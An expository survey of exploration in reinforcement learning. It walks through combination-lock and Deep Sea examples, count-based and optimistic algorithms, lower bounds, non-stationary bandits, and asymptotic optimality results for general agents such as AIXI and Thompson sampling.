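Suppose the agent plays at random for 10,000 episodes and then exploits. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) describes this rule as ε-greedy with ε dropped from 1 to 0. The random phase opens the lock in about 1% of runs. In the other 99%, the agent has earned 0.1 for giving up at the first step and nothing for anything else, so it gives up in every later episode. Each of those episodes lasts one step and adds no data about the other 19 steps. The agent would have the same data if the lock contained no prize, and then giving up would be the best policy.

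Over a million episodes, this agent's expected regret is about 892,000. Without any exploration it would be 900,000, so the 10,000 random episodes barely reduce it. Even a random phase of the best length, about 411,000 episodes, leaves a regret of about 749,000, compared with at most 20 for the agent with a memory.

Mixing greedy actions with random ones lowers the chance of success further. With ε = 0.1, the agent makes the right first choice only when a random action picks it, in one episode out of 20. It then has to guess the remaining 19 steps, so it opens the lock about once in 10.5 million episodes. If giving up also gave a small reward at later steps, smaller each time, the greedy action would be wrong at every step, and the chance of opening the lock would be 1/20^20, or about one in 10^26. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* makes the same point about combination locks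 in general, that greedy actions undo the progress random ones make.

The distracting reward can also be large. In a problem from *ReversedQ* (2026), the agent chooses between two locks with rewards of 0.25 and 1. An agent that opens the 0.25 lock and stops exploring gets 0.75 less than it could in every later episode, even though its policy is the best it has tried.

### Deep Sea

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, turned the lock into a test problem called Deep Sea. A diver starts in the top left cell of an N × N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. The action that moves the diver right varies from cell to cell. The diver reaches a chest in the bottom right cell only by moving right at every step. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. Each move right along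 the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N, which adds up to −0.01 in total.

An agent that only maximises its expected reward in the current episode never looks for the chest. The chest is worth 0 on average and the journey reduces the reward by 0.01, so moving left is the best choice for that episode. But looking for the chest would lose at most about 0.2 of reward in a 20 × 20 grid, and would add an average of 0.495 to the reward of every later episode.

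A cleverer agent might take an action only if it expects a good reward or new information immediately. Once it knows which action means "right" in the first cell, moving right there brings a penalty and teaches it nothing more immediately, so it also stops exploring before it finds the chest. Osband and colleagues call choosing actions partly for what they let the agent learn several steps later "deep exploration".

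An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it has looked, so it learns the best policy within N episodes. A randomised agent draws a plausible guess about the chest before each episode and acts on it throughout. Half of these guesses are optimistic, so it needs about 2N episodes. An agent that explores by randomly deviating from the greedy policy needs about 2^N episodes.

Experiments show the same contrast. In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, Vashishtha (2026) tested several algorithms on a 20 × 20 grid that always held treasure. All used small neural networks to estimate the value of each action, and each ran ten times for 10,000 episodes.

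| Algorithm | Average episodes to learn the best policy | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deep Q-network (DQN) | never, in ten runs | over 9,900 |
| 20 networks, each with a random starting bias | 5,210 | 4,922 |
| DP-DQN, Vashishtha's method | 602 | 418 |
| DP-DQN without invented data | never, in ten runs | over 9,900 |

A regret of 9,900 means losing nearly all the available reward. The standard network's failure is expected, since 10,000 random episodes have less than a 1% chance of finding the treasure. Before each episode, DP-DQN mixes the agent's stored experience with invented steps that have random rewards between 0 and 1, then trains the network on the mixture. The agent follows the trained network for the whole episode. The invented rewards make unvisited cells look promising. Without them, the agent learns only from steps that gave no reward and has no reason to go anywhere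 new.

Vashishtha also found that such an agent can stop exploring too soon if the invented data lose weight with every stored step, because thousands of unrewarded steps would outweigh them before the agent found the treasure. DP-DQN therefore reduces their weight according to the size of the network's prediction errors, so steps that the network already predicts well barely reduce it. On a 50 × 50 grid, where random play would need about 10^15 episodes, the method learned the best policy in about 1,900.

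These results come from one researcher testing his own method, but other work on Deep Sea found similar results for random exploration. In *Delightful Exploration* (2026), ε-greedy's performance fell rapidly in deeper grids, while directed methods held up.

### RiverSwim

In the combination lock, one try is enough to learn what an action does. In RiverSwim, a test problem from Strehl and Littman's *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (2008), some outcomes are random. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes a river with six states in a row. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds and gives a reward of 5 at the left end. Swimming right moves the agent forward with probability 0.35, or 0.40 from the first state, and gives no reward except at the right end, where the reward is 10,000, or 2,000 times the reward at the left end.

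If a failed stroke usually leaves the swimmer in place but pushes it back one state 5% of the time, an agent that always swims right reaches the far end after about 16 steps on average. An agent that picks directions at random takes about 940 steps, because each extra state roughly triples its time. With 20 states, the first agent would take about 62 steps on average and the second about 4.6 billion. An agent that stops exploring before it reaches the far end has seen rewards of 5 on the left and nothing on the right, so it stays on the left.

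### Known and unknown pairs

The remedy is to count how often the agent has taken each action in each state, and to plan routes to the state-action pairs with low counts. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the E3 ("explicit explore or exploit") algorithm, which is built on this idea. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there a set number of times, m. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least.

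In a known state, E3 makes two plans from the data it has collected. One earns as much as possible without leaving the known states. The other maximises the chance of reaching an unknown state within a set number of steps. If this chance is high enough, the agent explores, and otherwise it exploits. At least one of the plans is always useful. If the best policy earns much more than the best plan within the known states, the extra reward must come from reaching unknown states. The best policy must then have a good chance of reaching one, and the exploration plan's chance is at least as good.

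The agent in *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) assumes that every action in every state gives the highest possible reward until its observations show otherwise. It then needs only one plan, the one that looks best under this assumption, which leads it to an unknown state-action pair whenever the pair could be worth the steps needed to reach it.

In the 20-step lock, this agent can't get stuck on the small reward. After one try, it knows that giving up gives a reward of 0.1, while it still assumes that the other action leads to a reward of 1. It opens the lock within 21 episodes and then keeps opening it. It never tries about ten of the 40 actions, and it doesn't need to, because no action could lead to more than 1. If opening the lock gave a reward of only 0.8 and the agent still assumed that 1 was possible, it would try those ten as well before settling on opening the lock.

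### When the agent may exploit

Take an episodic problem where the total reward is at most 1, and suppose for now that the agent's estimates for known pairs are exact. The plan is optimistic, so its predicted reward is at least what the best policy really earns. The prediction can be wrong only if the agent reaches an unknown pair, and then by at most 1. Therefore

loss in an episode ≤ probability that the agent reaches an unknown pair in that episode

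If an episode has a 2% probability of reaching an unknown state-action pair, the agent's policy is within 0.02 of the best one, even if many pairs remain unknown. If the probability is high, the episode will probably add to the count of an unknown pair. With S states, A actions and m visits needed to make a pair known, the counts can increase at most S × A × m times before every pair is known. The expected number of episodes with a loss above ε is therefore at most SAm/ε. For a 20-step lock with 40 state-action pairs, m = 300 and ε = 0.1, that is 120,000 episodes. A 30-step lock raises the limit to 180,000, whereas random play would need a thousand times as many episodes as on the 20-step lock.

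Foster and Rakhlin analyse a smoother version, UCB-VI, which replaces the threshold with a bonus that shrinks as the agent gathers data on a state-action pair. They show that an optimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most the sum of its prediction errors along the path the agent takes. If the agent follows an optimistic plan and the results match the predictions, the plan must be nearly the best. Any error that matters therefore shows up as a difference between predicted and actual results, whereas a greedy agent's underestimates may not.

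Neither argument gives a time by which exploration ends. Strehl and Littman point out that an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment and will then make mistakes there. Theory can limit the number of mistakes but not when they happen. The agent also doesn't have to know that its policy is nearly optimal, as long as it follows such a policy most of the time.

An agent with a target reward can sometimes stop exploring with certainty. Li and Cheung's algorithm computes an optimistic estimate of the best policy's reward. Once the algorithm's permitted error is small enough, it can report that no policy reaches the target if even this estimate is too low. To accept a policy, the algorithm runs it in fresh episodes until a lower confidence limit on the policy's average reward reaches the target.

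### How many visits are enough

If m is too small, the agent can get stuck like a greedy one. Suppose R-MAX plays RiverSwim with m = 1. The first stroke to the right fails 60% of the time, and when it does, the agent records that swimming right from the first state leads nowhere. To find the far end, the agent needs at least one successful stroke in each of the five earlier states.

| Tries per action (m) | Chance that the data wrongly show the far end to be out of reach |
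|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.08% |

Estimating how often a stroke succeeds takes many more tries than seeing it succeed once. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 185 tries are enough to estimate the success rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 0.01. Small errors in these estimates also add up over an episode, so longer episodes need higher thresholds.

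Strehl and Littman calculate the threshold m from the required accuracy and error probability, and their algorithm ignores any data on a state-action pair after the first m visits. In practice, people often set the length of exploration by hand. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) adapts E3 to neural networks. Its experiments fix the number of exploration rounds in advance, because the accuracy setting that should trigger the switch to exploitation depends on the task and is harder to tune.

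A safe threshold can also waste a lot of time. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed an alternative called V-MAX, say that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because it explores at random within each state until it reaches the threshold.

### Environments that are slow for every agent

An agent learns the lock slowly only if it explores badly. In other environments no strategy can learn quickly, because each episode provides very little evidence.

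Suppose an episode has 20 steps and the agent starts in a waiting room, which it may leave at any of the first ten steps. It then chooses a path through three forks to one of eight rooms, where it takes one of two actions. Either action leads to a good or bad state with equal probability, and the good state gives a reward of 1 in each of the last six steps, so the agent's average reward per episode is 3. For exactly one of the 10 × 8 × 2 = 160 combinations of leaving time, room and action, the chance of the good state may instead be 60%, which raises the average for that combination to 3.6.

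Suppose the agent must name the better combination, or report that there is none, with an error probability of at most 5% in each case. The two-world argument applies to each combination separately. Each try provides 0.0204 of evidence, and the agent needs at least log 5 = 1.61, so it must try each combination at least about 79 times. An episode tests only one combination, so the agent needs at least 12,600 episodes, whatever exploration strategy it uses.

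The number of combinations grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the number of possible leaving times. The good state also pays for longer in longer episodes, so a smaller difference in probability produces the same loss. If H is the number of steps and each step pays at most 1, a loss of ε corresponds to a difference of order ε/H, which takes about H²/ε² tries to detect. The total is of order

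H³SA/ε²

episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, credit this lower bound to work by Domingues and others from 2021. It covers problems where the effects of an action may depend on the step, as they do in this example.

Osband and colleagues adapt earlier work by Jaksch and others to give a corresponding bound on regret. Over L episodes, every algorithm has regret of at least order H√(SAL) in some environment. With one state and one step per episode, this is the √(KT) rate for bandits. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers settled the exact limits for problems with finitely many states and actions only very recently, and not yet for every kind of MDP.

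### Exploring before the rewards are known

In reward-free exploration, an agent first runs a number of episodes without seeing any rewards, observing only how its actions change the state. It then receives a reward function and must compute a policy within ε of the best without collecting more data. The guarantee has to hold for every possible reward function, so a robot could learn how its movements work before anyone chooses its tasks.

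Ridel and Cohen proved that exploring well enough to find a good policy for every reward function takes at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes, which matches the best existing algorithms up to logarithmic factors. This is S times as many as an agent needs for one reward function. With S = 20 states, A = 2 actions, H = 20 steps and ε = 0.2, an agent needs about 8 million episodes for one reward function and 160 million for all of them, ignoring constant factors. The extra factor of S disappears if the reward function comes from a limited list that the agent knows in advance.

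The extra factor arises because an agent preparing for all reward functions has to learn the probability of each next state, since a later function could reward any group of them. With one reward function, it only needs to know how good the states resulting from each action are on average. The hard environments in the proof have actions that lead to many possible next states with almost equal probability. The agent can take these actions in many places and at many different times, and the later reward function gives reward only for leaving the starting state at one particular time and going to one particular place.

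Ridel and Cohen also give an algorithm, which works in three stages:

1. The agent receives artificial rewards of 1/(c + N), where N is the number of times it has tried an action in a state at a given step and c is a constant. The rewards for familiar actions shrink, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar ones. The algorithm averages the resulting policies into one exploration policy.
2. The agent follows this policy for a fixed number of episodes and estimates the effects of each action.
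3. Once it knows the real rewards, it plans with a penalty for every uncertain estimate.

The penalty is the opposite of the optimism in R-MAX. While the agent is still learning, overestimating an action leads it to try the action and learn its actual value. After exploration ends, nothing corrects an overestimate, so the agent is safer if it avoids actions it knows little about.

The agent can leave a state-action pair unexplored if every policy has only a tiny chance of reaching it, because even a large error there hardly changes the expected reward. In the example with 20 states, Ridel and Cohen's limit on that chance is on the order of one visit in 80,000 episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The agent still has to explore the last step of the combination lock, because the right policy reaches it every time, even though random play reaches it only about once in 500,000 episodes.

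For a limited list of reward functions, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm matches the lower bound at much coarser accuracies than an earlier algorithm by Li and others. In the example, ignoring constants and logarithms, Ridel and Cohen's guarantee matches the bound when ε is below roughly 1/400, while the earlier one requires ε below roughly 1 in 500 million. Neither guarantee matches the bound at ε = 0.2.

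### Problems that need no exploration

Some MDPs need no deliberate exploration, because the agent's actions do not affect the part of the environment it has to learn about. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* analyses these exogenous MDPs. The external part of the state, such as customer demand or the price of electricity, changes randomly by itself. The internal part, such as the stock in a warehouse, changes in a known way when the agent acts. The agent also knows the reward for each action in each state.

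Suppose a shop buys a perishable product for $3 and sells it for $10. Demand is 5 units on half of the days and 15 on the others. If the shop records demand every day, it can calculate what any order would have earned on each past day, whatever it ordered. Ordering 5 earns $35 a day, and ordering 15 earns an average of $55. If the shop chooses the order that looks best each morning, it will learn to order 15, just as the investor in the first section learns about stocks without buying them.

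The paper proves that, with finitely many states, a simple exploitation rule has regret of order H²X√K over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where X is the number of external states. The rule estimates how the external part behaves and acts as if the estimate were correct. The bound doesn't depend on the number of internal states or actions, so it doesn't grow with the size of the warehouse. A version for continuous internal states, such as the charge in a battery, also has regret of order √K, under extra conditions on how the values depend on the state.

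In simulations, exploitation also beat optimistic versions of the same algorithms. One set of simulations used five internal states, five external states, three actions, five steps and 250 episodes. The theoretical bound is useless at this size because it is about 2,000, while the total reward can't exceed 1,250. The experiments are therefore better evidence that exploitation works well over short horizons.

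The exception depends on all of these conditions. The paper proves that if either the rewards or the effects of actions on the internal state are unknown, every pure-exploitation algorithm has linear regret in some environment. The shop can also lose its advantage by recording sales instead of demand. If it orders 5 units a day, it sells 5 whether demand is 5 or 15. Its sales match the false belief that demand is always 5, so it keeps ordering 5 and loses an average of $20 a day. Similarly, a trader whose purchases move the market can't calculate from past prices what a different order would have earned.

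## Environments that change after exploration ends

The environments so far did not change over time, so an agent that had explored for long enough could rely on what it had learned. If rewards can change, an arm that did worse during exploration may later become the best one, and an agent that has stopped playing it will not notice.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, study bandits whose average rewards jump at unknown times, which they call breakpoints, and stay fixed in between. One of their examples is a radio user looking for a free channel when each channel's chance of being free changes over time. In this setting, regret is the loss compared with a player who always knows which arm is currently best.

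### A change between two tests

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) illustrates the problem with two arms that always pay 0.5 and 0. Suppose an optimistic agent adds a bonus of √(2 log(T)/n) to an arm's average after n plays. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, it plays the second arm 109 times, for a regret of about 55. These plays become rarer over time, with the 108th around round 414,000 and the 109th around round 819,000. If the second arm starts to pay 1 just after the 108th play, the agent doesn't find out for about 405,000 rounds. It loses 0.5 in each round, or about 200,000 in total.

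Garivier and Moulines proved that a rule with logarithmic regret in unchanging bandits must have regret of at least order T/log T in some bandit with breakpoints. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) generalizes this by showing that a rule with regret R on an unchanging two-armed bandit has regret of order T/R on some bandit with two breakpoints, if the horizon T is long enough.

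A two-environment argument shows why an agent that stops exploring can miss a later change. Suppose two arms have normal rewards with variance 1 and averages of 0 and −0.5. Over a million rounds, the Lai–Robbins minimum is about 110 plays of the worse arm. If the run is divided into 55 equal blocks of about 18,200 rounds, an agent at this minimum plays the worse arm an average of two times or fewer in at least one block. In the alternative environment, the second arm's average rises to +0.5 during that block only. Each play of that arm in the block provides 0.5 nats of evidence for telling the two environments apart, so two plays provide 1 nat. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the agent then plays the better arm for less than half of the block in at least 18% of runs, and each such run loses more than 4,500 in expected reward. The expected regret is therefore at least about 830, compared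 with about 55 if nothing changes.

Testing more often would shorten the blocks between tests, which reduces the loss after a change, but it would raise the regret in an unchanging bandit. The two losses balance at about √T, and Garivier and Moulines proved that no rule can guarantee regret of a lower order once breakpoints are possible. An agent can therefore guarantee logarithmic regret only if it can assume its environment will not change or can detect changes in some other way.

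### Forgetting old evidence

Garivier and Moulines analyse two algorithms that keep testing every arm because they discard or discount old results. Sliding-window UCB uses only the results from the last τ rounds. Once an arm's last play drops out of the window, the agent has no data on that arm and plays it again, so it tests every arm at least once in roughly every τ rounds. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of each past reward by a factor γ < 1 every round, so the confidence interval of a neglected arm widens until the agent returns to it.

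Faster forgetting requires more testing but shortens the delay after each change. In the bound for discounted UCB, the loss from testing grows in proportion to T(1 − γ), and the loss from delay grows in proportion to the number of breakpoints divided by 1 − γ. With four breakpoints in a million rounds, the two balance when 1 − γ is about 0.002, which gives the agent a memory of about 500 rounds. The agent can choose this value only if it knows roughly how many changes to expect.

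How much testing an agent needs also depends on whether it can see a change while it exploits. In a "rotting" bandit, arms can only get worse. An abandoned arm can become the best only if the arm the agent is pulling declines, and the agent can see that decline in its rewards. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* describes an algorithm for this case that comes within logarithmic factors of the best worst-case rate without knowing the horizon or the number of breakpoints.

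*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) notes that logarithmic regret bounds are also possible if all arms change at the same moment, since the arm in use then reveals the change. It applies this idea to a controller that keeps a system's output steady. An ideal controller leaves only unpredictable noise in the output, so extra variation is a sign that the system has changed. The controller can watch for extra variation during normal operation and explore only after an alarm, but the guarantee covers only changes that cause such variation.

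### Belief inertia

In the example with 109 tests, the optimistic agent recovers as soon as it tries the changed arm, because a single reward of 1 lifts that arm's rating above the other's. Mendelson and Tadmor show that an agent can also fail to recover. If it averages all its past rewards, it needs a lot of new evidence to outweigh the old, which they call belief inertia. They use this effect to prove that three standard rules have linear regret after a single change, with any tuning.

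Explore-then-commit is the easiest strategy to defeat. Suppose the agent tests two arms ten times each, and the arms pay 0 and 1. If the rewards swap in round 21, after the agent has committed to the second arm, it earns nothing for the rest of the run. With K arms, the regret is at least (1 − 1/K)T, however long the test lasts.

The ε-greedy rule never stops testing, but it can still fail when rewards change. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two arms give rewards of 0.5 and 0 for 5,000 rounds. The agent tests the second arm in about one round in 20, so it collects about 250 zeros. The second arm then starts to give a reward of 1. Its average reaches 0.5 only after 250 of these rewards, which takes another 5,000 rounds at the same testing rate. If the horizon is 10,000, the agent exploits the wrong arm almost to the end and loses about 2,300 in reward. A larger ε would not help, because the agent would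 have collected more zeros before the change. If ε is so small that the agent hardly ever tests, it fails when the arms' rewards are swapped just after the opening plays. For every ε, at least one of these two environments gives a regret of at least T/8 over T rounds.

For the optimistic agent, Mendelson and Tadmor begin with a long stretch in which every arm gives a reward of 0. Suppose there are two arms, and this stretch lasts for the first 24,000 of a million rounds. The agent alternates between the arms and plays each 12,000 times, after which both have a rating of 0.048, all of it from the uncertainty bonus. Then one arm starts to give 1 and the other 0.05. Because the ratings are tied, the agent next plays the worse arm in half of all runs. This play raises that arm's average by about 4 millionths and lowers its bonus by only 2 millionths, so the arm is now ahead. Its rating never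 falls back to 0.048 and eventually approaches 0.05, so the agent never plays the better arm again and earns 0.95 less than it could in each of the remaining 976,000 rounds.

This environment is designed for a particular horizon. In the version of UCB that doesn't know the horizon, the bonus of an arm the agent has stopped pulling grows with the logarithm of the current round. Here the agent would return to the better arm after roughly ten million rounds, so making it fail over a longer horizon requires a longer opening stretch of zeros. Mendelson and Tadmor's bound, 0.07 × (1 − 1/K) × T, holds for every sufficiently long horizon, but with a different environment each time. An explore-then-commit agent, by contrast, never recovers in the environment that makes it fail.

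If the algorithm restarts at regular intervals, a change can mislead the agent only until the next restart. But restarting also raises the lower bound on worst-case regret in a bandit that doesn't change. With d restart periods, that bound is √(KdT)/20. For two arms and a million rounds, using a hundred periods instead of one raises it tenfold, to about 707. If there are as many changes as periods, the regret of all three rules is linear again.

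### Optimality in the long run

In a bandit, a single play of an arm can provide evidence that the arm has changed. In other environments, such as the combination lock, the agent may find nothing new until it completes a long sequence of actions. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies the most general case, in which the environment can be anything that a deterministic computer program could simulate. The next reward may depend on the agent's entire history, and the environment never restarts.

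They measure performance by value, the discounted sum of all rewards from the present round on, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next reward then has a weight of 0.01. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. Lattimore and Hutter define two versions:

- Under strong asymptotic optimality, the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero.
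- Under weak asymptotic optimality, the average of this gap over all rounds so far shrinks to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

The best possible value is the highest value any policy could achieve from the agent's current position, so both standards ignore opportunities the agent has already destroyed.

### The up/down theorem

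Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all of these environments. The proof uses two actions, "up" and "down", and two environments. With a discount factor of 0.99, it runs as follows:

1. In the first environment, "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. The best policy is to play "up" forever, which has a value of 1/2.
2. Suppose the agent keeps starting runs of 29 "downs" in a row, again and again without end. The next 29 rounds carry just over a quarter of the total weight, so its value at the start of each run is at most 0.374. The gap of 0.126 keeps returning, which strong optimality forbids. After some cut-off round, the agent must therefore never play "down" 29 times in a row.
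3. The second environment is identical up to the cut-off. After it, "up" still pays 1/2 and "down" still pays 0, with one exception. The 29th "down" in a row pays 1, and so does every "down" from then on.
4. The agent never completes such a run, so it gets the same rewards in both environments and behaves the same way in both. Its value in the second environment is at most 1/2.
5. A policy that plays "down" from now on gets 28 rewards of 0 and then 1 forever. Its value is 0.99^28, or about 0.755. In every round after the cut-off, the agent therefore falls short of the best value by at least 1/4, and it never receives a reward that would reveal this.

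An agent that succeeds in the first environment must fail in the second, so it can't be strongly optimal in both. The second environment is in the class because the program simulating it can include the cut-off, which is a fixed number. The same proof works for every computable discount function, with a run length that may depend on the round.

As with the bandit bounds, the alternative environment depends on the agent. An agent that always plays "down" finds the prize in the second environment, but it earns nothing in the first.

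### The length of a test

The theorem applies even if the agent never gives up "down" completely. An agent that plays "down" once every thousand rounds tries it a million times in a billion rounds and always gets 0, but none of those tries provides evidence about the 29th "down" in a row. Even infinitely many runs of 28 would miss the prize. Unlike in a bandit, where the number of times an agent plays an arm determines how much it can learn about that arm, an agent here can try an action infinitely often and still under-explore.

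How long a strongly optimal agent can keep making short tests depends on the discounting. With a fixed factor of 0.99, one "down" lowers the value by 0.005. A deterministic agent that kept making such tests would never have its value converge to the optimal value, so it has to stop them too. If the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, the effect of each short test on its value shrinks, and the tests can continue forever.

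An agent's effective horizon is the number of rounds that carry nearly all of the discount weight. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore for an entire effective horizon at a time, infinitely often. A shorter period of exploration can miss a reward that would have been worth waiting for. If exploration ever ends, the environment may change afterward.

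### When success on average is impossible

Weak optimality allows infinitely many long tests, provided they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. This is impossible for an agent that looks too far ahead. Lattimore and Hutter's example gives the reward in round k a weight of

1/(k(k + 1))

These weights add up to 1/t from round t on, so half of the remaining weight always lies from round 2t on. At round 1,000, for example, rounds 1,000 to 1,999 together count as much as all later rounds. An adequate test must last about as long as the agent has already been running.

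The proof again compares two environments. In the first, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. If an agent chooses "down" from round t to round 2t, its value is reduced for much of that time, and by the end of the run its average value over all rounds is at least 1/64 below the best. If it makes such runs infinitely often, its average value never converges to the optimum, so a weakly optimal agent must eventually stop making them.

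In the second environment, a completed run of this kind makes "down" give a reward of 1 forever. An agent that starts the run now gets 1/4 for half of the weight and 1 for the other half, a value of 0.625. The agent that has given up long runs gets at most 0.5, so it loses at least 1/8 in every round and its average loss can't shrink to zero. Leike notes that both impossibility results apply only to deterministic agents.

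Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable deterministic agent is weakly optimal, even with ordinary discounting. A computable environment can simulate the agent and give a reward of 1 for whichever action the agent is about to reject, much like the opponent in Hartline's example. They consider this less worrying in practice, because such an environment must be about as complex as the agent and real environments are not usually adversarial. But if the environment contains another learning agent, they suggest that an arms race in complexity could result.

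### Exploring in bursts

Weak optimality is possible with geometric discounting, which uses a fixed discount factor such as 0.99. Lattimore and Hutter's agent numbers all the environments in the class. In most rounds, it follows the best policy for the first environment on this list that agrees with everything it has observed. In round t, with probability 1/t, it starts exploring for about log t rounds, choosing actions at random.

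On average, these bursts take up only about 100 of the first million rounds and a little over 200 of the first billion. But they keep occurring and grow longer without limit, so they eventually exceed the effective horizon, which has a fixed length under geometric discounting.

The agent succeeds because it eventually abandons any false model whose policy loses a noticeable amount of value in a fixed share of rounds. If it kept such a model, the probabilities 1/t over those rounds would add up to infinity, so it would start infinitely many bursts in them. Each burst has some fixed chance of matching the truly best policy for a whole effective horizon, which would produce a result that contradicts the model. The agent would then move on to the next environment on the list that fits its history. It can do this only a limited number of times, because the true environment is on the list and nothing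 can contradict it.

Single random actions would not be enough because, as with a combination lock, finding the reward can require several exploratory actions in a row. Lattimore and Hutter note that without bursts of exploration, one could build counterexamples like those in their impossibility proofs.

The guarantee puts no limit on how long learning takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, unlocking the prize in the up/down example takes three "downs" in a row, which coin flips produce in one burst out of eight. The agent can expect eight long enough bursts by about round 22,000. With a factor of 0.99, it needs 29 "downs" in a row. More than a trillion rounds pass before a burst lasts that long, and the chance that all 29 coin flips come up "down" is less than one in 500 million. The agent also cannot be built exactly as described, because no program can always find the first environment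 on the list that fits the history.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Bayesian agents can explore too little even though they weigh the value of information against the reward they give up for it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the most general agent of this kind, starts with a prior, a set of initial probabilities, over all computable environments and always follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not weakly optimal, as Hutter had conjectured it was, and published a fuller treatment as *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

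*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of why a Bayesian agent stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the possibility that it never gives a reward. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent also assigns a 25% chance to the second action giving a reward from the very start, so testing it once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tests the action at round 100 and gets 0, it then assigns only a 1 in 103 chance to the action ever giving a reward. Another test has an expected value of at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent never tests it again. If the second action starts to give a reward at round 1,000, the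 agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

Orseau's theorem is stronger because it covers every prior over all computable environments. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other leads through a long series of rounds without reward, then back to the start. The series gets longer the later the agent enters it, so that an agent entering at round t has a value of at most 1/t. With a discount factor of 0.99, the series lasts about 690 rounds for an agent that enters at round 1,000 and about 1,375 for one that enters at round one million.

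A reward-maximising Bayesian agent enters this series only a finite number of times. If it kept entering forever, its predictions about the results of its own policy would become accurate, so late in the run it would expect a value close to zero from entering. But it would also give the true environment at least as much probability as it did at the start, because no observation contradicts it. If this probability is 0.001, the agent expects at least 0.0005 from the safe action. Late enough in the run, entering is worth less than that, so the agent would stop. In an alternative environment that is identical until the last exploration, the neglected action then starts to pay 1, and the agent loses 1/2 in every later round without finding out.

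Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". At some point the agent judges its current policy good enough, and further exploration no longer seems worthwhile. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the underlying limitation, which is that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

Orseau's theorem shows that every prior fails in some environment, but some priors can ruin the agent's performance in nearly all of them. Leike constructs a "dogmatic prior" that gives, for example, 99% probability to environments where any departure from a fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent then expects a value of at most 0.01 from departing, so it never departs as long as it expects more than 0.01 from the fixed policy, however poor that policy is.

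### How random exploration avoids the theorem

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good exploration method, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate AIXI's problem. In general environments, Thompson sampling samples an environment from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a whole effective horizon, and then samples again. In the up/down example, the agent always gives some probability to an environment where the next long run of "downs" unlocks a prize, so it samples such an environment infinitely often and completes the run each time.

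Leike proved that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. He also showed that this implies sublinear regret if the agent can recover from its mistakes and its discounting meets some mild conditions. Where mistakes are irreversible, exploration itself can be ruinous. Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, however, because it infinitely often starts a long run that it carries on to the end, and its value is low during each of these runs.

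A random agent can avoid this by deciding afresh in each round. Suppose that in the up/down example, the agent plays "down" with probability 1/log t in round t, independently of its earlier choices. This probability shrinks to zero, so the expected loss over any effective horizon does too. But the chances of completing a run of 29 "downs" still add up to infinity over all future rounds, so the agent completes infinitely many of these runs. Step 2 of the proof doesn't apply to this agent because, even partway through a run, it will probably go back to "up" in the next round, whereas a deterministic agent that starts a run is certain to finish it.

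This simple rule does not work in every environment, because an important change may be visible only at very rare moments. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that explores with probability 1/t when something can be learned only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities in these rounds add up to 1, so the agent explores in only one of them on average and may miss them all. Reducing exploration more slowly would catch these moments but could still miss rarer ones.

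Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solve this by tying exploration to what the agent can still learn. Their agent, Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", normally follows the policy that looks best according to its Bayesian beliefs. It also considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to give as much information as possible. Information gain is the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs after the expedition and before it. In each round, the probability that Inq takes the next step of a given expedition of m steps is the smaller of

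1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × (expected information gain)

where η is a constant. The first quantity keeps the total probability of exploring from exceeding 1. It is 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/12 for two steps and 1/1,100 for ten. Inq never commits to an expedition. To complete ten steps, it has to choose to continue in ten separate random draws.

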